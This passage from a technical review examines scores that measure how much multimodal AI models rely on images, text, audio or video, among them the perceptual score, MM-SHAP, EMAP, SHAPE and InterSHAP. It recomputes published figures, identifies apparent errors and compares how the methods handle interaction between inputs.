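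They then trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone. It scored 68.65%, slightly better than the model that also had the videos and questions. An off-the-shelf program that rates whether text sounds positive or negative scored 66.7% without any training on SocialIQ. Correct answers tended to sound positive and incorrect ones negative. For example, the proposed answer "Sad and angry" appears three times among the low-scoring examples in the appendix and is wrong each time. Two years later, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) found that a moderately strong language model could learn to get perfect results on the dataset without the context or the question.

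In visual dialogue, a model answers a series of questions about a photograph by ranking 100 candidate replies to each. It also receives a caption. The three models tested lost at most 1.21 points when the captions were exchanged, and one lost nothing. Gat and colleagues suggest that the caption is redundant. That is plausible, but, as with the captioned banana, a drop of zero doesn't show that a model ignored the captions.

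The dialogue results also depend on how replies are scored. One measure rewards ranking a single reference reply highly, and the other gives credit for every acceptable reply. When the questions are swapped, the FGA model loses 51% of its performance on the first measure and LS loses 30%. On the second measure, FGA loses 45% and LS loses 63%, so which model relies more on the question depends on the measure.

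Gat and colleagues tested the score on crowd counting, in which a model estimates the number of people in a scene from a picture and a sound recording. Sound should matter more when the picture is poor. Since the task has no right-or-wrong answers, they replaced accuracy with one minus the average percentage error, which can go below zero, for example when a model counts 300 people in a crowd of 100. With good pictures, exchanging the sound lowered this measure by 3.83 points. With poor pictures, the paper reports a fall of 9.93 points, but the results it gives, 72.51% and 66.58%, differ by only 5.93. Either the fall is wrong or 66.58 is a misprint for 62.58. The task-normalised score for sound is then 14% or 24%, respectively, compared with 9% for good pictures, so the model relies more on sound when pictures are poor in either case.

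### Recomputing the published percentages

That slip is one of several. The preprint's main table gives the accuracies before and after each exchange, so readers can recompute the scores, and many of the listed VQA-CP scores don't match the results. For each type of question, the model-normalised scores are swapped between LMH and RMFE, a 2020 method that trains a model to draw as much information as it can from each modality. For example, LMH's image score on number questions should be 7.05 / 37.40, or 18.9%, but the table lists 15.4% for LMH and 18.8% for RMFE.

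The overall question scores matter more because Gat and colleagues use them in their argument. The printed scores are 86.3% for CSS, 55.9% for RMFE and 54.1% for LMH. By these scores, CSS relies far more on the question than the other two models do, which Gat and colleagues take as a hint that it uses the question as a shortcut. However, dividing the printed falls in accuracy by the printed accuracies gives about 86% for all three models.

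However, the printed overall falls are inconsistent with the results for the separate question types. An overall fall is a weighted average of the falls for each type, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. For CSS, exchanging the questions lowers accuracy by 38.3 to 42.4 points depending on the type, yet the printed overall fall is 49.96. The overall falls for RMFE and LMH are also too large. The results by type reproduce the other overall accuracies on VQA-CP to within a point if about 16% of the questions ask for a number, 29% for a yes or no and 55% for something else. With these weights, accuracy after the questions are exchanged is about 17% for CSS, 25% for RMFE and 23% for LMH, instead of the printed 7 to 8%.

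| Model | Accuracy | Image score, recomputed | Question score, printed | Question score from overall accuracies | Question score from question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | 57.89% | 37.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% | about 71% |
| RMFE | 54.20% | 44.8% | 55.9% | 85.9% | about 54% |
| LMH | 52.23% | 48.0% | 54.1% | 86.3% | about 55% |

The printed score for RMFE is close to LMH's score in the last column, and the printed score for LMH is close to RMFE's. The printed score for CSS matches the one in the second-to-last column. This may be because the table mixes two kinds of exchange. If partners came from the whole test set, as the published formula requires, questions about colours, objects or numbers would replace most yes-or-no questions. The model would then seldom answer "yes" or "no", and its accuracy on these examples could hardly exceed 29%. Its accuracy in the rows for yes-or-no questions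 is between 44 and 59%, so those exchanges apparently stayed within the question type. The overall figures of 7 to 8% are roughly what an exchange across all types would produce.

On this reading, CSS has no lead when questions are swapped across types and a lead of about 16 points when they are swapped within types. The published lead of 30 points comes from comparing one kind of swap with the other. Even a real lead would be weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model that made full use of every image would also fail when given a different question to answer.

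The image scores are better supported, because the overall falls in accuracy agree with the falls for each question type, and CSS still has the lowest score of the three after recomputation.

Some of the remaining errors are harmless. In the artificial-data experiment, the paper calculates task-normalised scores by dividing by the majority-answer accuracy instead of one minus that accuracy, which changes little when both are near 50%. Other errors could mislead a reader who looks up a single figure. For the image score of CSS on yes-or-no questions, the table gives 0.71% and 3.16%, depending on the normalisation, and the text gives 3.6%. The raw accuracies give 1.7% with task-normalisation and 0.7% with model-normalisation. The task-normalised question score of CSS on the same questions should be about 110%, but the table gives exactly 100%, and the paper reports that no score exceeded 100%.

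LXMERT's worked example probably contains an error too. On VQAv2, weighting the accuracies by question type (about 13% number, 38% yes-or-no and 49% other) reproduces eleven of the twelve overall accuracies almost exactly. The exception is LXMERT's accuracy with exchanged images, which should be about 34.5%, not 36.46%. That figure also appears in the CSS row, where it fits, so someone may have copied it by mistake. With the corrected figure, LXMERT would lose 34.5 points, and both of its normalised image scores would be about 50%.

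Nobody could have found these problems from the normalised percentages alone. Anyone who publishes a perceptual score should therefore also publish the number of questions of each type, the accuracy on each type before and after the exchange, and the pool from which the partners came.

### Do more accurate models use images less?

Gat and colleagues report "a surprisingly consistent trend across four popular datasets": newer and more accurate models perceive the visual data less than their predecessors. Readers can check this against the paper's raw results in the table below, which lists the models on each dataset from least to most accurate and uses the corrected figure for LXMERT. The visual-dialogue rows use the measure that gives credit for every acceptable reply, and LS (CE) is a version of LS tuned for that measure.

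| Dataset | Model | Accuracy or equivalent | With exchanged images or video | Fall in points | Fall as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | LMH | 54.33 | 27.90 | 26.43 | 48.6% |
| VQAv2 | BUTD | 63.09 | 34.38 | 28.71 | 45.5% |
| VQAv2 | BAN | 65.67 | 35.09 | 30.58 | 46.6% |
| VQAv2 | LXMERT | 68.97 | about 34.5 | about 34.5 | about 50% |
| VQA-CP | LMH | 52.23 | 27.14 | 25.09 | 48.0% |
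| VQA-CP | RMFE | 54.20 | 29.91 | 24.29 | 44.8% |
| VQA-CP | CSS | 57.89 | 36.46 | 21.43 | 37.0% |
| SocialIQ | Baseline | 64.84 | 63.79 | 1.05 | 1.6% |
| SocialIQ | FGA | 67.38 | 64.42 | 2.96 | 4.4% |
| Visual dialogue | FGA | 56.00 | 46.73 | 9.27 | 16.6% |
| Visual dialogue | LS | 64.89 | 51.50 | 13.39 | 20.6% |
| Visual dialogue | LS (CE) | 75.24 | 57.45 | 17.79 | 23.6% |

Only VQA-CP shows the trend. On the other three datasets, more accurate models have a larger fall in points. They also have a larger fall as a share of accuracy, except for LMH on VQAv2. With the other measure for visual dialogue, LS still performs better than FGA and relies more on the image, although LS (CE) has the lowest performance and the highest image score. The crowd-counting results come from a single model, so they can't be used to test the trend.

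Even on VQA-CP, the trend comes from a small part of the data. Accuracy falls by nearly the same amount across all three models for number questions, and likewise for "other" questions. Yes-or-no questions account for almost all the difference between CSS and LMH, and the retraining experiment showed that nearly all of CSS's gain in accuracy came from changed answer frequencies. These results support a concern about CSS on VQA-CP, but not a general claim about better models.

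The raw accuracies also allow a more informative comparison than the scores. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose by almost six points from BUTD, a 2018 model, to LXMERT with the right photographs, but hardly changed with exchanged ones, so the improvement came from questions that LXMERT could answer only with the right photograph. Accuracy on VQA-CP also rose by almost six points from LMH to CSS with the right photographs, but by more than nine with exchanged ones.

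These models all date from 2018 to 2020, and more recent results don't support the general claim either. In the image-free tests by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro was the most accurate of the three tabulated models and also gained the most from the images.

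## Scoring reliance by changes in the model's output: MM-SHAP

In 2022 Parcalabescu and Frank proposed MM-SHAP as an alternative to scores based on accuracy. It measures how much each input changes the model's output, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers have since applied it to models that write text, answer questions about music and transcribe speech.

### Two arguments against counting right answers

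Parcalabescu and Frank first argue that a wrong answer may still be based on the image, as it was for the shaded green banana. Their second argument concerns image–sentence alignment, where a model judges whether a caption fits a photograph. If the photograph shows a dog and the caption describes a cat, a model that compares the two will correctly answer that they don't match. If a tester then replaces the photograph with one of a bus, "no match" is still the right answer, so accuracy doesn't fall and the photograph gets a score of 0 even though the model used it.

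This second argument is right about a single mismatched pair but weaker for a whole test set. If half the pairs match, a perfect model gets nearly all of the matching half wrong after the exchange and still gets the other half right. Its accuracy falls by about 50 points, while the accuracy of a model that ignores photographs doesn't change, so the average drop still distinguishes the two models. The zero for the dog also comes more from the replacement than from the use of accuracy. The model's estimated probability of a match is near zero with both the dog and the bus, so a score based on probabilities would also be near zero.

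The argument from wrong answers doesn't have these limits. But it supports any score that measures changes in the output, including simpler ones than MM-SHAP, such as the procedure of Javadov and colleagues, which compares a model's answers only with each other.

### Dividing credit between two inputs

MM-SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a model this way, researchers treat its inputs as the players and its output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, as the proceeds. Suppose that probability is 0 with no input, 0.4 with only the text, 0.1 with only the image and 0.9 with both.

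| Order | Added by text | Added by image |
|---|---|---|
| Text first, then image | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Image first, then text | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.9, the whole change in the output, and the text's share is 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%. Removing one input at a time from the full set would instead give 0.8 for the text and 0.5 for the image, which add up to 1.3, more than the whole change. *SHAPE* (2022), which proposes a Shapley score for whole modalities, makes the related objection that the perceptual score leaves out a modality's marginal contribution.

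With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

φ(*j*) = sum over all sets *S* without *j* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the inputs in *S*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. (Parcalabescu and Frank's printed formula omits a division by *n*, which makes every value too large by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged.)

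Shapley values are the only way of dividing the output that has four properties: the values add up to the total change in output, inputs that contribute equally get equal values, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and when two games are combined, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two games. These properties guarantee a fair division of whatever the model does on incomplete inputs, but not that its behaviour on those inputs is informative. Pârcălăbescu (2024) concedes in *Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers*, the dissertation that followed from this work, that MM-SHAP is only as good as the explanation method underneath it.

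### From words and patches to a text share

In MM-SHAP the players are pieces of the input rather than whole modalities. The text pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the image pieces are rectangular patches. Parcalabescu and Frank estimate a Shapley value for every piece, drop the minus signs and add up the results for each modality:

text share = sum of |φ| over text tokens / sum of |φ| over all text tokens and image patches

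The image share is the remainder. A text share of 50% counts as balanced.

The researchers leave out a token by replacing it with a placeholder used in the model's training, and leave out a patch by setting its pixels to zero. They alter the picture instead of the features the model computes from it, because the features of one region can carry information about its neighbours. Images paired with longer texts are split into more, smaller patches, so that the two modalities have similar numbers of pieces. Most examples have 16 patches.

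An exact calculation would need the model's output for every combination of pieces. With 40 pieces, about the average for captions in the MSCOCO photograph collection, there are 2⁴⁰, or roughly a trillion. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore sample 2*p* + 1 combinations for *p* pieces, or 81 here. One caption and photograph took 2 seconds with the model ALBEF, 3 with CLIP and 15 with LXMERT on a single graphics card. At those speeds, 1,500 pairs take 50 minutes with ALBEF and more than six hours with LXMERT. The perceptual score needs only 11 runs per example to cover both modalities.

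Parcalabescu and Frank average the shares over a test set and justify this by citing the additivity of Shapley values. However, the shares are ratios of absolute Shapley values, and additivity does not extend to such ratios. The average is still a usable summary, but an example on which neither input had much effect counts as much as one on which both had a large effect.

### Text shares of six models

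The 2022 experiments covered LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF fine-tuned for different tasks. CLIP processes the image and the text separately and compares them only at the end, whereas LXMERT and ALBEF also combine them in intermediate steps. All the models judged captions. LXMERT and one version of ALBEF also answered questions about photographs.

Some captions matched their photographs, and some were randomly taken from other photographs. A third group came from VALSE, a benchmark that makes true captions false by changing one word or phrase, such as a number or an action. The last column of the table gives the percentage of VALSE photographs for which the model rated the true caption above the altered one.

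| Model | Text share, visual questions | Text share, matching captions | Text share, random captions | Text share, true VALSE captions | Accuracy on VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 51.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| CLIP | – | 50.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% | 64.0% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (MSCOCO) | – | 63.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| ALBEF, image retrieval (Flickr30k) | – | 61.1% | 56.6% | 60.6% | 72.1% |
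| ALBEF, locating described objects | – | 56.6% | 58.9% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| ALBEF, visual questions | 66.7% | 64.1% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 50.7% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that different models lean towards different modalities, contrary to earlier claims that all models favour the same one. On VALSE, CLIP is balanced, LXMERT leans towards the image and ALBEF towards the text. But LXMERT's text share rises by 27 points when a random caption replaces a matching one, which is about as large as the widest gap between any two models in the table. LXMERT can therefore be called a visual model only for certain inputs.

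The shares varied between examples with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Over 1,500 examples, the average has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the gaps between most of the models are too large to be chance. A single example's score is much less certain, because some of the spread comes from sampling so few combinations. Parcalabescu and Frank sampled ten times as many combinations for the examples they illustrate.

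### Little correlation with accuracy

On VALSE, the rank correlation between an example's text share and whether the model got it right was around 0.02 for most models and types of caption, and rarely reached 0.12. Parcalabescu and Frank take this as a sign that text share and accuracy measure different things. The low correlation is consistent with that, but it could also occur if the text share were noisy for single examples or measured nothing.

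The comparison of two counting tests is more informative. In the first test, both the true and the altered captions have small numbers. In the second, the true captions have large numbers and the altered ones have small numbers, to catch models that prefer the small numbers common in training data. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% on the first test to 42.6% on the second, while its text share hardly changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. We would expect this if LXMERT used the same strategy on both tests and it worked only on the first. However, a preference for small numbers is a textual shortcut, and no one could detect it from a nearly balanced text share.

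How much ALBEF relies on text depends on the task it was fine-tuned, or trained further, to do. Across its four fine-tuned versions, the text share on VALSE ranges from 56.0% for the one trained to locate described objects to 62.4% for the one trained to answer questions about images. Parcalabescu and Frank do not compare these versions with ALBEF before fine-tuning, so their figures do not show whether each task raised or lowered the text share.

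### The disagreement over LXMERT

For LXMERT on visual questions, Gat and colleagues report a fall of 41.6 points when they swap the questions and 32.5 points when they swap the photographs, and infer that the model relies more on text. MM-SHAP gives a text share of 51.5%, which Parcalabescu and Frank call balanced.

Most of the gap comes from a difference in scale. If we treat the two falls as parts of a whole, the question accounts for 41.6 / 74.1, or 56%. That share becomes 55% if the fall for the photographs is 34.5 points, which is probably the correct value for the published figure. The conversion is crude, since falls for separate inputs don't have to add up to a fixed total, but it leaves a difference of only 3 to 5 points.

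The two scores could differ by that much or more for several reasons. Exchanging the question makes nearly every answer wrong, because the new question asks for something else, such as a number instead of a colour. A partly masked question may still show what kind of answer is needed. The perceptual score also counts only changes between right and wrong answers, while MM-SHAP includes changes in probability that leave the answer the same. And the two teams tested under different conditions, since LXMERT's accuracy was 68.97% in one experiment and 72.5% in the other.

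Parcalabescu and Frank nevertheless write that they disagree with Gat and colleagues and agree with Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, who found in 2021 that LXMERT relied more on images. As evidence they cite a text share of 41.9%, but that figure comes from VALSE, where LXMERT judges captions, whereas Gat and colleagues tested it on questions. When Parcalabescu and Frank tested LXMERT on questions, it relied slightly more on text than on images, with a text share of 51.5% on the dataset that Gat and colleagues also used and 57.8% on GQA, another collection of visual questions.

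The two scores are compatible, because a model can lose more correct answers when given the wrong question than when given the wrong photograph, even if parts of the question and parts of the photograph affect its probabilities about equally. A fair comparison would compute both scores on the same version of LXMERT, with the same questions and replacement inputs.

Parcalabescu and Frank also tried deleting each input entirely. LXMERT's accuracy fell to 31% without the image and 8% without the text. They attribute these drops more to the definition of the task than to the model, since nobody can answer a question without knowing what it is. This objection to deletion is reasonable, but it also applies to MM-SHAP, because masking the words "what color" removes the task too, and the text share counts the resulting change as reliance on text.

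### Direction and cancellation

MM-SHAP drops the minus signs, which hides whether a piece of the input raised or lowered the output. In one example, the photograph shows a thumb and a phone, and the altered caption mentions a keyboard. The word "keyboard" correctly lowers ALBEF's estimate that the caption fits, but raises CLIP's and LXMERT's. MM-SHAP counts the word toward reliance on text in both cases.

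Absolute values can also make a modality look influential when its effects largely cancel out. If two words contribute +0.5 and −0.4 and one image patch contributes +0.3, the text moves the output by only 0.1 overall, a third as much as the image, yet its MM-SHAP share is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75%. That share may suit some questions, because the model did process both words, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know which modality decided the answer. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) likewise criticises MM-SHAP for discarding the direction of contributions and information about how the inputs combine.

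Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose a patch's true value is zero because it raises the output in some combinations and lowers it in others. One small sample of combinations may put the value at +0.02 and another at −0.02. Over a test set, these errors would cancel out if their signs were kept, but with absolute values each adds 0.02. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that approximation errors average out over a dataset, which is true of the Shapley values but not of their absolute values. If the text and image have similar numbers of pieces, such errors would tend to pull the shares towards 50%.

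*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) keeps the sign of each effect. It reports one effect for restoring the image, one for restoring the text and a joint effect for what remains. In the example with outputs of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, these would be 0.1 for the image, 0.4 for the text and 0.4 for the joint effect. The paper also calculates shares for display, but these are undefined when all the effects are zero.

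### Shares without a size

Because MM-SHAP reports only shares, a model with values of 0.006 for text and 0.003 for image gets the same text share, 67%, as one with 0.6 and 0.3. The ALBEF version trained on visual questions may respond to its inputs as weakly as the first of these. It rejected every VALSE caption, true or altered, yet its text share is 62.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that MM-SHAP still gives indicative results for a model that fails a task completely. The model's probabilities may have changed without crossing the threshold for a match, but the share doesn't show whether they changed by half or by a thousandth. A reader would need the sums of the absolute values to find out.

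### How finely to cut the inputs

The split can also depend on how the researcher divides the inputs into pieces, even when the model, photograph and caption stay the same. In the captioned banana example, either the caption or the photograph is enough for the answer "green". If each counts as one piece, each gets half the credit. The researcher could instead cut the photograph in two and keep the caption whole. If each half is recognisable as a green banana, any of the three pieces is enough, so each gets a third of the credit and the text share drops to 33%. If neither half is recognisable without the other, the caption gets two-thirds of the credit and each half a sixth, so the text share rises to 67%.

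Parcalabescu and Frank divide both modalities into the same number of pieces, which prevents the crudest imbalance but not this one. It also makes the way the photograph is cut depend on the length of the caption. Pârcălăbescu acknowledges that patches can break up objects and suggests cutting along the boundaries of meaningful regions instead.

Splitting each modality into the same number of pieces is harder with video. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) warns that a modality with very many pieces can be over-represented because its many small values add up to a large total, and it adds a second score based on the average per piece. The choice of score can reverse a result. If 100 pieces of video have absolute values that sum to 2 and 10 words have values that sum to 1, the video's share is 67% by the totals and 17% by the averages. The averages are also biased, because every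 irrelevant frame lowers the video's score.

### Models that write their answers

The models of 2022 chose from fixed answers or gave a matching score. Later models write their answers one token at a time, so each input piece has a separate Shapley value for each output token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to such models. They divide each output token's values by the sum of their absolute values to give every output token the same weight. They then average each piece's results over the whole answer before dropping the signs and calculating the shares. A patch that contributes +0.2 to one token and −0.2 to the next therefore counts as zero. They describe averaging as a fair strategy but say they can't certify that it is better than the alternatives.

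They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each on 100 examples per dataset, usually with 36 patches per image. In the caption task, the model saw a photograph and two captions and chose the one that matched it.

| Model | Accuracy, visual questions | Text share, answers | Text share, explanations | Accuracy, choosing captions | Text share, choosing captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 99% | 88% |
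| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that these models are heavily text-centred. The caption results suggest that such a model may still need the image. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose the right caption every time with an image share of 4%. If the wrong captions came from other photographs, as in the 2022 experiments, the wording gave no clue, and a model without the image would have been right about half the time. In that case, the image determined the model's choices despite its small share.

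A two-input calculation suggests why. Suppose the output is the probability of writing the correct letter, "A". Without the prompt, the model doesn't know to answer with a letter, so the probability is 0 with or without the photograph. With the prompt alone it is 0.5, and with both it is 1. The Shapley values are 0.75 for the text and 0.25 for the image, so the text share is 75% even though the model uses only the image to choose between the letters. The text share includes the effect of telling the model what form of answer to write, as well as any help in choosing the answer. This may explain some of the gap between the shares of about 90% here and the more balanced ones of 2022, because a model with a fixed set of outputs depends less on a prompt for the form of its answer. Pârcălăbescu leaves open whether the cause is the models' design, their training or linguistic cues in the test questions.

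The text shares were lower when the models explained their answers, though only slightly for mPLUG-Owl3. On VALSE, they fell further when the models reasoned before answering, for example from 85% to 75% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. Parcalabescu and Frank find it inconsistent for a model to answer without relying much on the image and then rely on it more for the explanation. A less worrying reading is that explanations contain more words about the image, and those words depend on it more than a letter or a "yes" does.

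The computation takes much longer than it did for the earlier models. For the LLaVA-NeXT models, computing and comparing the contributions to an answer and to its explanation took about 25 minutes per example, or 42 hours for 100 examples.

MM-SHAP gives each token its own value, so it can also measure how much a model relies on part of an input rather than a whole modality. *CV-Probes* (2024), for instance, uses these values on 50 examples to measure how much the verb in a caption contributes to a model's judgement that the caption fits the image.

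### Music and speech

Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, were the first to apply MM-SHAP to audio language models. They used multiple-choice questions about recordings from the MuChoMusic benchmark and cut each recording into as many segments as the text had tokens. Qwen-Audio answered 44% of the questions correctly with an audio share of 23%, while MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly with an audio share of 50%. Removing a worked example from the prompt, which also made the audio segments longer, lowered the audio shares by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

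MU-LLaMA, the more balanced model, was therefore the less accurate one. Two models are too few to establish how accuracy and reliance relate, but there are good reasons not to take MU-LLaMA's 50% audio share as a sign that it used the audio well. Its negative contributions were as strong as its positive ones, and the score added their magnitudes together. Qwen-Audio sometimes used the audio successfully despite its low share. When it named a bell, the positive contributions to the word "bell" often came from the part of the recording where the bell sounds, and other questions about single sounds showed the same pattern.

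Morais and Fuentes then asked Qwen-Audio to describe the recordings instead of choosing an answer, and its audio share rose to 73% (the paper prints "0.73%"). Describing music depends on the recording more than answering MuChoMusic's questions does, since text-only models do as well on those questions as models that take audio input. The multiple-choice prompt probably also shifted credit to the text, as in the example of the letter "A". Changing the task changed Qwen-Audio's audio share by more than the difference between the two models.

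Speech recognition allows a stronger test, because researchers can make one input worse by known amounts. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) studied six models that transcribe speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. They sampled 2,000 combinations per calculation, and two sampling methods gave similar results. One model's sound encoder produces twice as many features per second as its video encoder, so they masked its sound features in pairs to avoid favouring sound. Like Morais and Fuentes, they dropped the signs of the Shapley values before adding them up over output tokens, so their shares aren't directly comparable with the ones Parcalabescu and Frank calculated for models that generate text.

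With clean sound, most models had audio shares between 63 and 73%. Under heavy background chatter, the shares fell to between 39 and 46%. A drop is what one would expect if the models relied more on lip movements when the sound got worse, and it is some of the best evidence that the score reflects actual reliance. Auto-AVSR was the exception, with an audio share of about 57% at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues point out that it combines sound and video with fixed weights.

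They interpret the 39 to 46% audio share that remains under heavy noise as a persistent bias towards audio. The score alone can't establish this, because nobody knows what the share should be. Noisy speech still carries some information, and Pârcălăbescu calls the question of a model's correct balance puzzling and somewhat philosophical.

The results for clean speech are harder to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of reliance. Auto-AVSR's video share is about 43%, yet removing the video hardly changes its error rate, and the model fails almost completely when given only the video. This is probably because most of the sampled combinations leave gaps in the sound, which the model fills partly by using the lip movements. If so, the share reflects how the model handles damaged recordings, even though the recording it received was intact.

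## Separating joint use of the inputs from separate use

A single share for each modality, such as MM-SHAP's text share, can't show whether a model had to combine its inputs or could have used either one alone. Artificial tasks show this difference clearly.

In the matching task, a photograph shows a green or a yellow banana, a caption reads "green" or "yellow", and the model must determine whether the two agree, which they do half the time. Neither input helps without the other. In the colour task, the photograph and caption always agree and the model must name the colour, so either input is enough. In the split task, the model must also name the colour, but half the examples give it only in the photograph and half only in the caption. The table gives the accuracy of a model that makes the best use of the inputs it is given and guesses when they don't determine the answer.

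| Task | Neither input | Image only | Text only | Both | Shapley value of each input | Loss without one input | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 50 points | +0.5 |
| Colour | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 points | −0.5 |
| Split | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 25 points | 0 |

In the matching task, the photograph adds nothing on its own and 0.5 when the caption is already present. In the colour task, it adds 0.5 on its own and nothing when the caption is already present. The photograph's Shapley value averages the two additions, so it is 0.25 in both tasks, even though a broken camera would make a system useless for the matching task and would not affect its performance on the colour task.

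### The interaction term

The last column of the table comes from this calculation:

interaction = v(both) − v(image only) − v(text only) + v(neither)

Here v is the accuracy or any other output under study. The result is positive if an input adds more to v when the other input is present, negative if it adds less, and zero if it adds the same amount either way.

Kang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost far more accuracy when they removed both pictures and sound than the sum of its losses when they removed each alone. This amounts to an interaction of about −25 points.

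An input with a Shapley value near zero can still help a model use its other inputs, and a positive interaction is evidence of this. On one task in *Lluna* (2026), which tests models with missing modalities, subtitles had an average Shapley value of −0.007 nats (a unit of information), but their interactions with the sound and with the pictures were both about +0.029 nats.

The size of an interaction depends on which output v stands for. Suppose a model doing the colour task gets 2 points of evidence for the right answer from the photograph and 2 from the caption, adds them, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. The probability is 0.5 with no input, 0.88 with either input alone and 0.98 with both. The interaction is zero in points of evidence, −0.28 in probability and −0.5 in accuracy. The interaction in accuracy can therefore be negative even when the model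 only adds the evidence from the two inputs.

### EMAP: replacing a model with a sum

Hessel and Lee's *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* introduces a test of whether a model's accuracy depends on more than adding separate contributions from its inputs. The test, called empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), replaces a trained model's scores with those of the closest additive model, which scores the text and the image separately for each possible answer and adds the two scores.

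With *N* test examples, the tester runs the model on every text paired with every image, or *N*² pairs. The new score for example *i* is then

average for text *i* over all images + average for image *i* over all texts − average over all pairs

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model comes closer, in squared difference, to the original scores over those pairs. The tester then compares the accuracy of the original and replacement scores on the real examples.

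In the matching task, each caption agrees with half the photographs and each photograph with half the captions, so all the averages are the same and the replacement performs at chance. Models can solve the colour and split tasks by adding a separate score for each input, and EMAP leaves the accuracy of such models unchanged. EMAP therefore detects the need to combine inputs, but it doesn't distinguish inputs that duplicate each other from inputs that are each useful for different questions.

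Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on artificial data that required multiplying features from two inputs. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then applied EMAP to LXMERT on two visual question datasets designed to require both inputs. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQAv2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% on VQAv2 and 18.1% on GQA, so LXMERT also used information from each input separately.

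EMAP made surprisingly little difference on six of seven tasks that nobody had balanced in this way, such as judging the intent of Instagram posts, the popularity of Reddit posts and the sentiment of tweets. On those six, it changed the best model's result by at most 0.4 points. The models and their additive replacements gave the same answer in more than 95% of cases on average, about as often as two training runs of the same model did. On the seventh task, judging how a tweet's text and image relate, EMAP lowered the best model's result by 2.4 points.

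On one of the sentiment tasks, a simple additive model scored 76.1%, while a model able to multiply text features by image features scored 80.9%. The better model's additive replacement still scored 80.7%, so almost all of the gain came from better processing of each input separately, which EMAP preserves however complicated that processing is. Without the additive replacement's score, a researcher would naturally credit the gain to combining text and image.

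Hessel and Lee leave open whether the seven tasks need joint reasoning. The models may have had too little data to learn it, or may have processed each input too poorly to have anything useful to combine. Additive models can also imitate some joint rules. If each input is a single yes or no, they can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, including "answer yes only if both inputs are yes". But when each input had three yes-or-no features, Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million rules and found none that an additive model could reproduce perfectly.

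Like the perceptual score, EMAP relies on mismatched pairs that would never occur in practice. It also takes a lot of computation because it uses so many pairs. Hessel and Lee tested LXMERT on random samples of 500 questions, and each sample required 250,000 pairs.

### SHAPE: contribution and cooperation

*SHAPE* (2022) needs far fewer runs because it compares accuracy only with both inputs, with each alone and with neither. A modality's contribution is its Shapley value divided by the model's accuracy, and the cooperation score is the interaction term. To remove one input, the paper replaces it with zeros. A model's response to all zeros depends on arbitrary details of training, so when both inputs are missing, the paper instead uses the accuracy of always giving the majority answer, which depends only on the dataset.

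The paper compares several ways of fusing inputs on three datasets. On tweets with pictures, a model that joined the inputs at the start was 95.0% accurate. The text contributed 64.4% and the picture 0.5%, and the cooperation score was 1.0%. On recordings of people speaking, with transcripts, the same design was 80.2% accurate, but the text contributed only 11.5% and the sound nothing. The text contribution is low because always answering "positive" already scores 71.0%.

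The task in the third dataset, SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. *SHAPE* treats the two sentences as modalities. A model that exchanged information between them at every stage had an accuracy of 84.9% and a cooperation score of 51%, compared with 69.8% and 10.6% for a model that joined them only at the end. These results support the paper's conclusion that earlier fusion is better when a task needs both inputs.

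However, the contribution and cooperation scores aren't separate evidence. In the SNLI model with a cooperation score of 50.95%, the weaker sentence's contribution was 25.49%, almost exactly half. The same ratio appears in the tweet results and in most of the others. The formulas give this ratio when the weaker input alone yields no better accuracy than the majority answer, because a Shapley value includes half of the interaction. The ratio holds only if the paper also divided cooperation by accuracy, a step its printed formula omits. Publishing the four accuracies would let readers calculate the contributions, the interaction and the drop in accuracy from losing either input.

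### InterSHAP: interaction as a share of the output

Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, wanted a score that also works without correct answers. Their InterSHAP uses the model's output probabilities. With two modalities, the score for one example is

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|interaction| + |image alone − neither| + |text alone − neither|)

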